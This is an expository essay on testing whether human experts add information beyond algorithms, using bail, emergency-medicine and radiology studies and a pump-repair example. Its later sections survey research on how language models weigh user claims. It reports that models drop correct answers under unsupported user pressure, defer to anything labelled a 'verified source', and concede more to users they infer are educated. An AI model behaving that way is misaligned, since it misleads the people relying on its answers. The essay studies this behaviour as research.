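Suppose the assistant correctly chose between the bearing and the seal for 80 of 100 pumps, while the engineer and a colleague were each right about 68. The colleague agreed with the assistant on 64 of the 80 pumps it got right and 16 of the 20 it got wrong. He agrees 80% of the time either way, so his answer doesn't help the assistant judge whether it is right. The engineer agreed on 56 of the 80 it got right but only 8 of the 20 it got wrong. The assistant is right 88% of the time when she agrees and 67% of the time when she disagrees. Only the engineer's judgment adds information, even though she and her colleague are equally accurate and both are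 less accurate than the assistant.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example with a much less accurate expert. The outcome is the sum of two signals and some random noise. An algorithm sees only the first signal but reads it exactly. The expert sees both, but notices only whether each is positive (+1) or negative (−1), and her forecasts contain some noise of their own:

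outcome = first signal + second signal + noise

algorithm's forecast = first signal

expert's forecast = sign of first signal + sign of second signal + her own noise

When the first signal is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1, the algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Even the best linear rescaling of her forecasts leaves an error of 1.92. But only her forecast reflects the second signal. Subtracting the sign of the first signal from her forecast and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's forecast would reduce the error to about 1.21.

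An expert who ignored the second signal would also forecast less accurately than the algorithm, and her forecasts would be useless to anyone who had the algorithm. An analyst can tell these two experts apart only by looking at cases where the algorithm provides no further information.

### Swapping judgments between matched cases

Alur and colleagues' test, called ExpertTest, starts from a simple idea. If a person knows nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, then among cases with identical inputs it shouldn't matter which of her judgments goes with which case. The test works as follows:

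1. The analyst collects past cases, each with the algorithm's inputs, the person's judgment and the outcome.
2. The analyst pairs up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
3. The analyst adds up the person's errors.
4. For each pair, the analyst tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the two judgments change places while the outcomes stay where they are. The analyst then adds up the errors again.
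5. The analyst repeats step 4 many times, perhaps 1,000, and counts how often the shuffled judgments did better than the real ones, settling ties at random. That share is roughly the probability that someone with no extra information would have done this well by luck.

Suppose two pumps have the same sensor readings. An engineer blames the bearing in the first and the seal in the second, and she is right about both. Swapping her judgments would turn two correct answers into two errors. If both pumps had bad bearings, she would have one error with or without the swap. With yes-or-no judgments, a swap therefore changes the number of errors only if both the judgments and the outcomes differ. Such a swap always adds or removes one missed fault and one false alarm, so it doesn't matter which is worse.

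In the example with two signals, the test detected the expert's extra information in 94% of simulated datasets of 1,000 cases. When Alur and colleagues matched cases on both signals, leaving the expert nothing to add, the test wrongly detected extra information only 3% of the time.

The matching criterion determines what kind of private knowledge the test can detect. If two pumps have identical logs, skill at reading logs can't help the engineer tell them apart, so a positive result means that she observed something that isn't in the logs. The assistant could instead pair pumps to which it gave the same probability, even if their logs differed. A positive result would then mean either that she had observed something outside the logs or that she reads the logs better than the assistant does. Matching on probability is more useful for deciding whether to listen to her, while matching on logs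 shows whether a better model with the same data could ever replace her.

### Patients who look identical on paper

Alur and colleagues used the test on 3,617 people who came to one of three emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. A physician had to decide whether to admit each patient to hospital. Physicians can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin level, to rate a patient's risk.

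The physicians seemed to add little when judged by accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients went on to have an outcome that justified admission, and their decisions were correct 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the physicians. Admitting only patients with scores above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time, but it would have sent home more than a quarter of those who needed care.

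The researchers then found 500 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair made the decisions worse in 21 pairs, better in 2 and no different in 477. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the swap would have been equally likely to improve or worsen the decisions in each of those 23 pairs, and the chance of a split at least this favourable to the physicians would be about 1 in 30,000. So no algorithm restricted to those facts could capture everything the physicians knew. For example, a physician can ask whether a patient takes blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding worse. The score leaves these drugs out, and they may be missing from the patient's records.

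The test is much less precise about how much the physicians knew. The ratio of 21 to 2 suggests that, among patients with the same nine facts, the odds of a bad outcome were about ten times as high for those admitted as for those sent home. But there were only 23 informative pairs, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 90.

ExpertTest also assumes that the analyst sees every outcome and that the person's judgment doesn't affect the outcomes, and neither was quite true here. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital after discharge. An admitted patient may receive urgent treatment that an equally ill patient at home never gets, so some of the 21 pairs may reflect the effect of admission itself. Alur and colleagues consider this a small problem because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on treatment,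 and because they could see when discharged patients came back, though only to the same hospital system.

The pairs also weren't matched by hospital. If one hospital admitted patients more readily and also had sicker patients, its decisions would correlate with outcomes even if its physicians had no extra information about any patient.

Imperfect matches are a more general danger. In a simulation with 500 cases and three continuous inputs, the expert knew nothing extra, but the test wrongly detected extra information every time when it used as many pairs as possible. The cases in the later pairs were too different, and the expert was responding to differences in inputs that the algorithm also had. Using fewer, closer pairs reduces this problem but leaves less data. An assistant that reads long sensor logs will almost never find two identical cases, so it would have to match cases on its own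 estimate or use another kind of test. Alur and colleagues suggest training two models, one with the person's judgments and one without, and comparing how well they predict new cases.

### Using human judgment only where algorithms run out

A positive result doesn't show which patients the physicians knew more about. A sample of 2,893 of these patients contained 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of people. Testing each group separately at the usual 5% level could produce about 33 false positives.

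Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use larger groups. They call a set of cases indistinguishable to a class of algorithms if, within that set, the covariance between any such algorithm's predictions and the outcomes is no larger than some small number α. The cases needn't be identical, as long as none of the algorithms can usefully tell them apart.

The method divides all cases into sets of this kind. Within each set, it fits a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment, and it uses that formula for new cases. If her judgments are unrelated to the outcomes in some set, the formula there ignores them. Alur and colleagues proved that the mean squared error within each set is then lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least

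4 × (covariance of judgment and outcome)² − 2α

So a person who does worse than the best algorithm overall can still improve on it in the sets of cases where her judgment adds information.

They tried the approach on 500 chest X-rays, looking for partly or fully collapsed lungs. Three radiologists and eight leading algorithms did about equally well on average. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapse on 148 of the X-rays, so their predictions couldn't distinguish between these patients. The published rates imply that 106 of the patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42, but she also wrongly cleared 17 of the 106.

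The radiologists had only the X-rays, like the algorithms, so their advantage on these cases came from skill and not from an extra observation. However, the "truth" was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so a habit that most radiologists share would have looked like skill.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied the patients with bleeding again in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They used seven sets of patients instead of 669 groups. Within each set, no small decision tree could usefully separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. On 724 patients held back for testing, physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within these sets. But using those decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

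The sets were more useful for deciding when to ask a physician. One rule consulted physicians about a single set and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need to be in hospital, while physicians alone admitted 77%. But it admitted only 97.4% of the patients who needed to be there, and medical guidelines call for at least 99%, so the researchers warn that it may be unsuitable for real use.

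### Information that changes no decision

The radiologist who cleared 18 healthy patients and 17 ill ones was right about 107 of the 148 X-rays. The algorithms, which predicted a collapse every time, were right about 106. Her readings clearly carried information, but following them would have reduced the number of errors only from 42 to 41.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that tests like ExpertTest measure the wrong thing for deciding when to consult someone, because consulting a person is worthwhile only if her answer could change the action taken. They prove that the value of consulting her equals the expected gain from switching to a better action after hearing her answer, where the gain is zero if the original action is still best.

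Suppose the assistant estimates a 20% chance that the bearing is at fault, and its figures for the two kinds of engineer described earlier hold even among pumps that look alike to it. An indiscriminate engineer, who blames the bearing in 60% of bearing faults and 40% of other faults, moves the estimate to 27% if she blames it and 14% if she doesn't. If opening the housing is worthwhile above 10% and a day's shutdown above 50%, her answer changes neither decision. A discerning engineer, who blames the bearing in 80% of bearing faults and 10% of other faults, moves the estimate to 67% or 5%, so her answer could change either decision.

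For 100 such pumps, the discerning engineer would blame the bearing 24 times and be right in 16 of them. If a justified shutdown saves a day and a needless one loses a day, asking her saves a net eight days. Asking the indiscriminate engineer saves none, even though her answers are informative.

Shah and colleagues tested this with five radiologists, who each judged X-rays for five conditions alongside a model. They measured how much each reading improved the prediction and how much it improved the decision. When a missed disease and a false alarm counted equally, the two measures correlated at 0.48 on average. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, the correlation was −0.05. When a false alarm counted five times as much, the readings improved decisions for only 7 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Even among the cases where radiologist and model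 disagreed most, about 97% of the readings would not have changed the decision.

The measure can also help decide where to use scarce human attention. When all errors counted equally, having a radiologist review the 10% of X-rays with the highest expected benefit raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing the 10% where the reading was likely to be most informative raised it by 4.6 points, and choosing at random raised it by 3.9. An engineer will answer only so many questions, so the assistant should ask about pumps where her answer could change its advice. It shouldn't conclude that her other answers are worthless, because two clues may change a decision together even if neither would alone, and an answer that doesn't matter today may matter if the cost of a shutdown falls.

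### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Overrides are a natural place to look for private knowledge, because a person who departs from an algorithm's recommendation at least believes she knows better. The most detailed study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020, in which 62 judges in a large American city decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

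An override may reflect a preference instead of a belief. A judge who thinks detention does great harm may agree with the algorithm about the risks and still release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct among those people with the misconduct that would have occurred if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released.

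The same correction applies to pumps. An engineer who opens 30 of 100 pumps will probably find more bad bearings than an assistant that would have opened only 10. A fair test compares the engineer's 30 pumps with the 30 that the assistant rated most likely to have a bad bearing.

A harder problem is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail, so they had no chance to miss a court date. Leaving them out could bias the comparison, because judges may have detained them for good reasons that the score doesn't reflect.

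Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by using the way the court assigned cases. Among defendants arrested at about the same time, it was largely a matter of chance which judge heard a case, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They took all defendants whose risk scores were below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group that the judge released against the rate of misconduct among those released.
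3. They drew a line through the judges' points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimated how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in the group had gone free, which is exactly what the algorithm would do at that cut-off.
4. They repeated this for other cut-offs and compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

Judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random.

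Experienced judges may have done worse than chance. About 15.9% of the defendants they released went on to commit misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Judges detained about 17% of defendants, so if both figures are right, only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct. That 9% is very uncertain because the gap between 15.9% and 14.7% is only slightly larger than the standard error of the estimate. The 70% figure is also uncertain, by about 14 percentage points either way. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain.

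Without the correction for missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved. But the researchers didn't have to extend the lines far, because some judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and made no assumption about how the remaining defendants would have behaved, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

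The judges might also have been trying to prevent violence instead of missed court dates. Counting only violent crime gave similar results, as did weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so the differences between judges weren't just luck.

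It would have been very hard to pick out the better judges in advance. Years of experience didn't predict who they were, which fits the weak link between seniority and accuracy in Burgman and colleagues' workshops. Gender, political affiliation, a law degree and having worked as a prosecutor didn't predict it either. The better judges also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. The only clear difference was that judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

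To find out whether the better judges had private information, the researchers first compared how the better judges and the others used the facts that the algorithm also had, and found that both groups used them in much the same way. They then trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts alone, and estimated what would have happened if the judges had always followed their group's predicted pattern. The two patterns would have led to almost identical rates of misconduct. In their actual decisions, the better judges did better than their pattern, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came from how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

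Most of this information wasn't secret, because judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The report included the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted, none of which went into the risk score. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They gave too little weight to the officer's warnings about aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

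The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely moved. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

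Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive. They sorted judges into groups by performance, then used the same cases to show that the better group outperformed its usual pattern. A lucky judge could have landed in that group and appeared to have private information. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, because the results from earlier and later cases agree, but it probably exaggerates the gap between the groups somewhat.

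An assistant could check the engineer similarly, by learning to predict from the sensor logs what she usually says and then seeing whether she tends to be right when she departs from that prediction. If she normally blames the seal when the pressure drops slowly, but today she blames the bearing, something outside the logs may have changed her mind. Her record in such cases would show whether what changes her mind is usually informative.

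### Other studies of overrides

Research in other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a screening algorithm hired worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines on treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, weren't justified by differences in how much patients stood to benefit, and that many physicians' departures were no better than random.

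By contrast, another medical study, by Finkelstein and colleagues, found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Physicians who depart from the guidelines even when their own health is at stake may know something the guidelines leave out. But the study doesn't establish this, since physicians could also be overconfident about treating themselves.

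There is also contrary evidence on bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which judges received a risk assessment for some cases but not others. It found that the assessments didn't make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), the score's recommendations were unnecessarily harsh and produced more false positives than the judges did. Part of the score's lower accuracy may therefore have come from a stricter threshold rather than from worse ranking of defendants by risk. Angelova and colleagues remove that difference in thresholds by making their comparison at equal release rates.

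*Man and machine* also describes work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is consistent with the 90% figure, because 20% is a minimum and the 90% also includes judges whose decisions are merely noisy.

People may add more when their job includes gathering information. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes college advisers who work with an algorithm. By talking to students, the advisers get information that the algorithm doesn't have, and they use it to choose how to help. An engineer who goes to look at the pump is more like these advisers than like a bail judge who reads a report for a few minutes. But the paper notes that people with extra information often misjudge when to override an algorithm.

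None of this supports a general rule for interpreting an override. Hiring managers who overrode more often had worse results, but among bail judges, how often they overrode was unrelated to skill. The assistant needs data on how the engineer's own overrides turn out.

### Running such a test on an assistant's users

To test whether the engineer adds information, the assistant would need to record the following for every pump:

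- **Its own estimate before she gave her opinion,** together with the data behind it. An estimate made afterwards may already include what she knows.
- **Her judgment before she saw that estimate.** This includes the pumps on which they agreed. A log of overrides alone would leave out many of the cases that the test has to match.
- **What she had already seen or read.** Her answer may only repeat another chatbot's analysis of the same logs.
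- **What people did next.** Replacing several parts at once can hide which one was at fault.
- **What the fault turned out to be,** checked in the same way whoever was right.
- **The plant and the type of pump.** Bearings may fail more often at one plant, and engineers there may blame them more often. Pairing pumps from different plants would then make everyone look better informed than they are.

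The log will have gaps where nobody opened the pump. The method that worked for bail can't fill them, because it needs many decision-makers who receive similar cases more or less at random, and the assistant has only one engineer. The assistant could instead ask the plant to open a few randomly chosen pumps that the staff would otherwise leave alone. That is reasonable only where opening a pump is quick and cheap.

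Even a complete log may contain too few useful cases. In the emergency-room study, only 23 of the 500 matched pairs could affect the result. Suppose the assistant pairs pumps that it gave a 20% chance of having a bad bearing. If the engineer's rates are the 80% and 10% used above, about 24% of pairs will differ in both her judgments and the outcomes. Five such pairs would usually be enough to detect her knowledge, so the assistant would need about 42 pumps, or 17 months of repairs at 30 a year. If her rates are 60% and 40%, it would need about 500 pumps, or 17 years. Both figures assume that every estimate is close to 20%. In practice the estimates will vary, so finding good matches will take longer.

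A failed test is weak evidence that a particular person's judgment adds no information. In simulations by Alur and colleagues where paired cases always had opposite outcomes, the test with 200 cases reliably detected only experts who ordered at least 75% of pairs correctly. With 1,200 cases, it could detect experts who ordered 60% correctly. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues considered their own estimates too imprecise to reliably identify how any single judge performed.

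When the record is short, the assistant can use every case, including those without a close match, by fitting a formula that raises its own log-odds when she blames the bearing and lowers them when she doesn't. It can then check whether the adjusted estimates score better on later pumps. This relies on the formula being roughly right, whereas exact matching makes no assumption about how her judgment relates to the logs.

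Pooling many engineers' cases gives an answer much sooner, as it did for the emergency physicians, but the answer is about engineers in general and can mislead about an individual. In the bail study, judges did worse than the algorithm on average, but about one in ten did better, and their backgrounds gave little indication of which ones would. If a pooled test suggests that engineers add nothing, the assistant can lower its starting estimate for each of them, but it should keep recording their judgments in case one is an exception.

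## How language models weigh what users tell them

Few assistants will have a log of the engineer's past claims. When she writes "It's the bearing", a language model usually just answers, and its training largely determines how much her message influences the answer. Researchers have mostly studied this with factual questions whose correct answers they know, and the imaginary user hasn't observed anything that would justify changing the model's answer.

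### The same claim from different people

Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. The sentence presented the answer as the user's own belief or attributed it to a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool that the model had called.

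Every kind of source influenced the models' answers. A user's unsupported opinion had more influence than a friend's, but apparently credible sources had far more than either. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. For most models, a user's report of a tool's result was nearly as persuasive as the tool itself.

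The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a grader checking for accuracy would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). Following a source can be the right response even when its claim is false. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 95% and the suggested answer 3%. If the question has ten options and the source spreads its mistakes evenly, a source that is right 90% of the time gives a likelihood ratio of 81 for the suggested answer over the model's. The odds of the suggested answer against the model's rise from 3:95 to about 2.6:1, so the model should switch. If the source is right half the time, the ratio is 9 and the model should keep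 its answer.

Small models can give a user's unsupported opinion a great deal of weight. When a user told Llama-3.1-8B "I believe the answer is" and named a wrong option, the model's odds for that option typically rose about 270-fold. On a question with four options, that increase would be justified only if users were right about 99% of the time. When the same claim came from a source described as reliable, the odds rose about 660-fold.

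A label can be enough to make a language model trust a source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". Seven of eight models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro, then abandoned between 45% and 88% of the trivia answers they had originally got right.

Models also give way more easily when they were less confident to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each question many times to measure how consistent their answers were, and later suggested a new wrong option. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched to that option 13.9% of the time when its earlier answers had all agreed and 29.9% of the time when they had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%.

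Bayes' rule requires some difference of this kind. A likelihood ratio of 8 raised the assistant's probability from 20% to 67% in the pump example, but it would raise a probability of 2% only to 14%. Switching is harder to justify after a model has given the same answer 50 times, although a model can be consistently wrong.

### Separating the opinion from the user

An opinion can be evidence whoever holds it, so a model that moves toward the user's view isn't necessarily being sycophantic. BASIL, the method that Atwell and colleagues developed, tries to isolate the extra movement that occurs because the opinion is the user's. Applied to the pump, it would ask the model for the probability of a bearing fault in three situations:

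1. The model has only the evidence, such as a report of a grinding noise.
2. The model has the same evidence, and the prompt adds that Sam believes it is the bearing.
3. The model has the same evidence, and the user says that she believes it is the bearing.

The change from the first answer to the second shows how the model responds to someone else's opinion, and the change from the second to the third shows how much further its answer shifts when the opinion is the user's.

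Atwell and colleagues measured these changes in log-odds. For GPT-4o mini, another person's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.38 on average, and attributing it to the user multiplied them by a further 1.08. Together, these would raise a probability from 20% to 27%. For Llama 3.2 3B, another person's opinion slightly lowered the odds, while attributing it to the user nearly doubled them.

These effects are tiny compared with the factor of 270 for Llama-3.1-8B. The studies used different models, questions and measurements. Atwell and colleagues asked models to state a probability, while Shapira and colleagues used the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers.

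The comparison with Sam works well for the tasks in the study, which included predicting how a conversation would end and judging whether an action was moral. The user had no obvious advantage over Sam in either. But in the pump case, the user has stood next to the machine and Sam may never have seen it. An assistant that gave their views equal weight would ignore a good reason to listen to her.

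BASIL also makes the comparison with Bayes' rule described earlier. After hearing the user's opinion, models that had already overreacted to the evidence generally moved further from the Bayesian answer, while those that had underreacted moved closer. Atwell and colleagues consider this improvement an accident rather than better reasoning.

But their Bayesian answer uses only the original evidence and leaves out the opinion. If an assistant correctly gave the engineer's claim a likelihood ratio of 8, this measure would count the resulting change as an error. To use it on people with private knowledge, researchers would also have to estimate how likely the person is to state that opinion if it is true and if it is false.

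### When users say they are experts

Claiming expertise makes little difference to how often language models agree with a user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each. When the user stated a wrong answer as her belief, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Whether she claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. In the two models the researchers examined internally, representations of beginners and experts largely overlapped.

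In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. When users claimed expertise, or said they had none, the models' average accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points. Stated confidence mattered more. Users who said they weren't very sure were the least persuasive, whether they were right or wrong.

The most persuasive wording was "We think the answer is", which reduced accuracy by 29 points when the suggested answer was wrong. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may have changed the task, because it attributes the answer to the model as well.

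Experts whom the user cites have a larger effect. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models moved further toward an answer when a more expert source endorsed it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues also found that models generally yielded more to experts. They attribute this to the user's expertise, but their prompt cites a third party, such as the attending physician.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) suggests two reasons why Wang and colleagues found so little. They described users by level of skill rather than by a recognised role such as "board-certified physician". Models may also discount "I am a professor" because any user can claim authority.

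But any user can also write "a professor says". Claiming to be an expert and quoting one both rest on the user's word, so a model that discounts one should discount the other, unless people invent experts less often than they invent their own credentials. Currently, a model might give the engineer's hunch more weight if she attributes it to an unnamed vibration specialist than if she says she is one.

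A small response to an unverified credential may be about right. In the earlier example, the assistant gave the engineer a 50% chance of being discerning rather than indiscriminate, and her claim raised its estimate from 20% to 41%. If her saying she was certified raised that chance to 60%, the estimate would become 45% instead of 41%. The more serious problem in Wang and colleagues' results is how often the models agreed with everyone, including beginners.

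### Less sycophantic or just more stubborn?

A model that rarely gives in to users may have good judgment, or it may rarely change its answers, whatever users say. Shapira and colleagues tested this with questions in which half the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. The table shows how often two of the models adopted them.

| Model | Suggestions from the user | Suggestions from credible sources |
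|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that accepted every correct suggestion and rejected every wrong one would score 50% in both columns. Opus 5 scored 27% with credible sources, so it must have rejected at least 46% of their correct suggestions. Sonnet 5 scored 98%, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between users and credible sources.

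Instructions to resist the user had a similar side effect. Some prompts mentioned only users but also made models less responsive to credible sources. Across the frontier models, the reductions in responsiveness to users and to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87.

To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed some of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

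1. They collected 512 cases in which the model gave in to an unsupported opinion or doubt from a user, and 512 ordinary questions and tasks.
2. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely the sycophantic answers would become if w were zero. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the model's loss, which is higher when an answer is less likely.
3. They made the same kind of estimate for the ordinary tasks and protected the weights that mattered most to them.
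4. They set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest scores to zero, about one in ten million.
5. They tested the model on claims from experts, textbooks and tools, none of which they had used to choose the weights.

On new questions with reworded opinions, Llama gave in to users 40.3% of the time, down from 57.6%, and Qwen 27.9% of the time, down from 50.6%. Removing random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The models' general abilities stayed largely intact, but they accepted corrections from reliable sources less often.

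In Llama, a reliable source's correct claims lost more influence than a user's wrong claims. The typical factor by which the source's correct claim raised the odds fell from about 460 to 17, while the factor for the user's wrong claim fell from about 270 to 38. In Qwen, the user's wrong claims lost more influence.

When the researchers chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched those they had first chosen using examples of sycophancy. Repeating the first selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70–85%. Sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources therefore seem to share part of their mechanism, so a developer who suppresses one may weaken the other.

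Kumar and Chopra found a pattern in each model's internal activity that appeared when a user endorsed a wrong answer, and another that appeared when a "verified source" did. Removing the user pattern from Qwen3.5 reduced agreement with wrong users by 42 percentage points and agreement with wrong sources by only 11, which suggests that the two influences overlap but can be partly separated.

The two patterns were less clearly separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user pattern did. Kumar and Chopra also tested only wrong claims, so they don't know whether the models would still have accepted correct information.

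### Evidence that comes from the user

Models can also give too little weight to what users tell them. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models in two situations. In one, the model had answered correctly, and the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the other, the model had answered incorrectly and received a note with relevant evidence.

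Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure but corrected only 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing the note. When the same note began with "I think", as if the evidence were the user's own, the model corrected 53.9%. Adding "I think" reduced corrections in all four models by 7 to 15 percentage points.

This combination is worrying in the pump case. "I heard grinding before I looked at the logs" deserves more weight than "I'm sure it's the bearing", but a model may discount the report of grinding because it comes from the user and overreact to the expression of certainty.

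Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers by 33 percentage points. But it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers, by 54 points when it saw the note and by 49 when the evidence seemed to come from the user. Training it only to accept evidence could instead make it give in more often to unsupported pressure. On maths problems, the rate of corrections rose by 15 points, but the rate of giving in to such pressure also rose, by 12.

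### What a model assumes about the user's education

Models also form impressions of users who say nothing about themselves. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* describes work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that Llama internally estimates a user's age, education and income. Researchers can read these estimates from the model's activity with a simple detector, and can also change them. When Chen and colleagues changed them, the model planned cheaper trips for users it represented as poor.

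A follow-up experiment in 2026 tested whether the guess about education affects how Llama responds to corrections. It used one old model, Llama-2-13b-chat, and one kind of task, so current models may behave differently. At first, the model had correctly answered a school maths problem, and the user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. The experimenter then tested conversations in which the model was wrong and the user was right.

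Steering the model meant pushing its internal activity toward the pattern for an educated or an uneducated user. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The measure d′, which earlier compared responses to real and invented terms, here compares responses to right and wrong corrections.

| Steering | Wrong corrections accepted | Right corrections accepted | Right ÷ wrong | d′ |
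|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| Toward "educated" | 97% | 99.5% | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Toward "uneducated" | 39% | 64% | 1.64 | 0.64 |

The ratio in the fourth column measures how strongly the model's acceptance of a correction indicates that the correction is right. If half of all corrections are right, 58% of those the model accepts without steering are right. The figure falls to 51% for users it treats as educated, so its acceptance of their corrections is almost no evidence that they are right. For users it treats as uneducated, the figure is 62%.

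A ratio of this kind tends to rise when a model accepts fewer corrections of any kind, so it doesn't show that the model judges corrections better when it takes the user to be uneducated. The d′ figures allow for this and are fairly similar, so steering mainly changed how readily the model accepted corrections. With equal numbers of right and wrong corrections, the model would make the right choice 62% of the time without steering and 62.5% of the time when steered toward "uneducated".

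However, the errors would affect different people. The model rejected 36% of accurate corrections from users it treated as uneducated, compared with 0.5% from those it treated as educated.

One reader objected that an assistant for programmers should defer more to a good programmer than to a novice. That is reasonable when the assistant can't check the claim. But this model could have redone the arithmetic, and its replies were shortest when it conceded most often, which suggests that it didn't. The experimenter replied that a user's identity may affect whether the model checks again, but the result of the check should decide the answer.

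The assistant can't calculate whether a bearing is grinding, so the engineer's expertise matters there. Her general education is a poor substitute for that expertise. A mechanic who left school at 16 may have opened hundreds of pumps, and a model that silently gave his report less weight because of his schooling would be discounting the person most likely to know.

### Can a model tell who is an expert?

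A single message reveals little about expertise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, had a language model rate the expertise shown in 1,198 questions about a business software platform, from 0 for a novice to 2 for an expert. Questions from intermediate users averaged 0.43 and those from experts 0.53, when accurate ratings would have averaged 1 and 2. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to decide whom to believe.

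Experts also wrote slightly longer sentences and used nearly twice as many technical terms, though still only about one term in every five questions. These signs may be unfair as well as weak. An engineer writing in her second language may use short sentences, and a skilled mechanic may call a part by its workshop nickname. Someone who copies a paragraph from a manual would look more expert than either of them.

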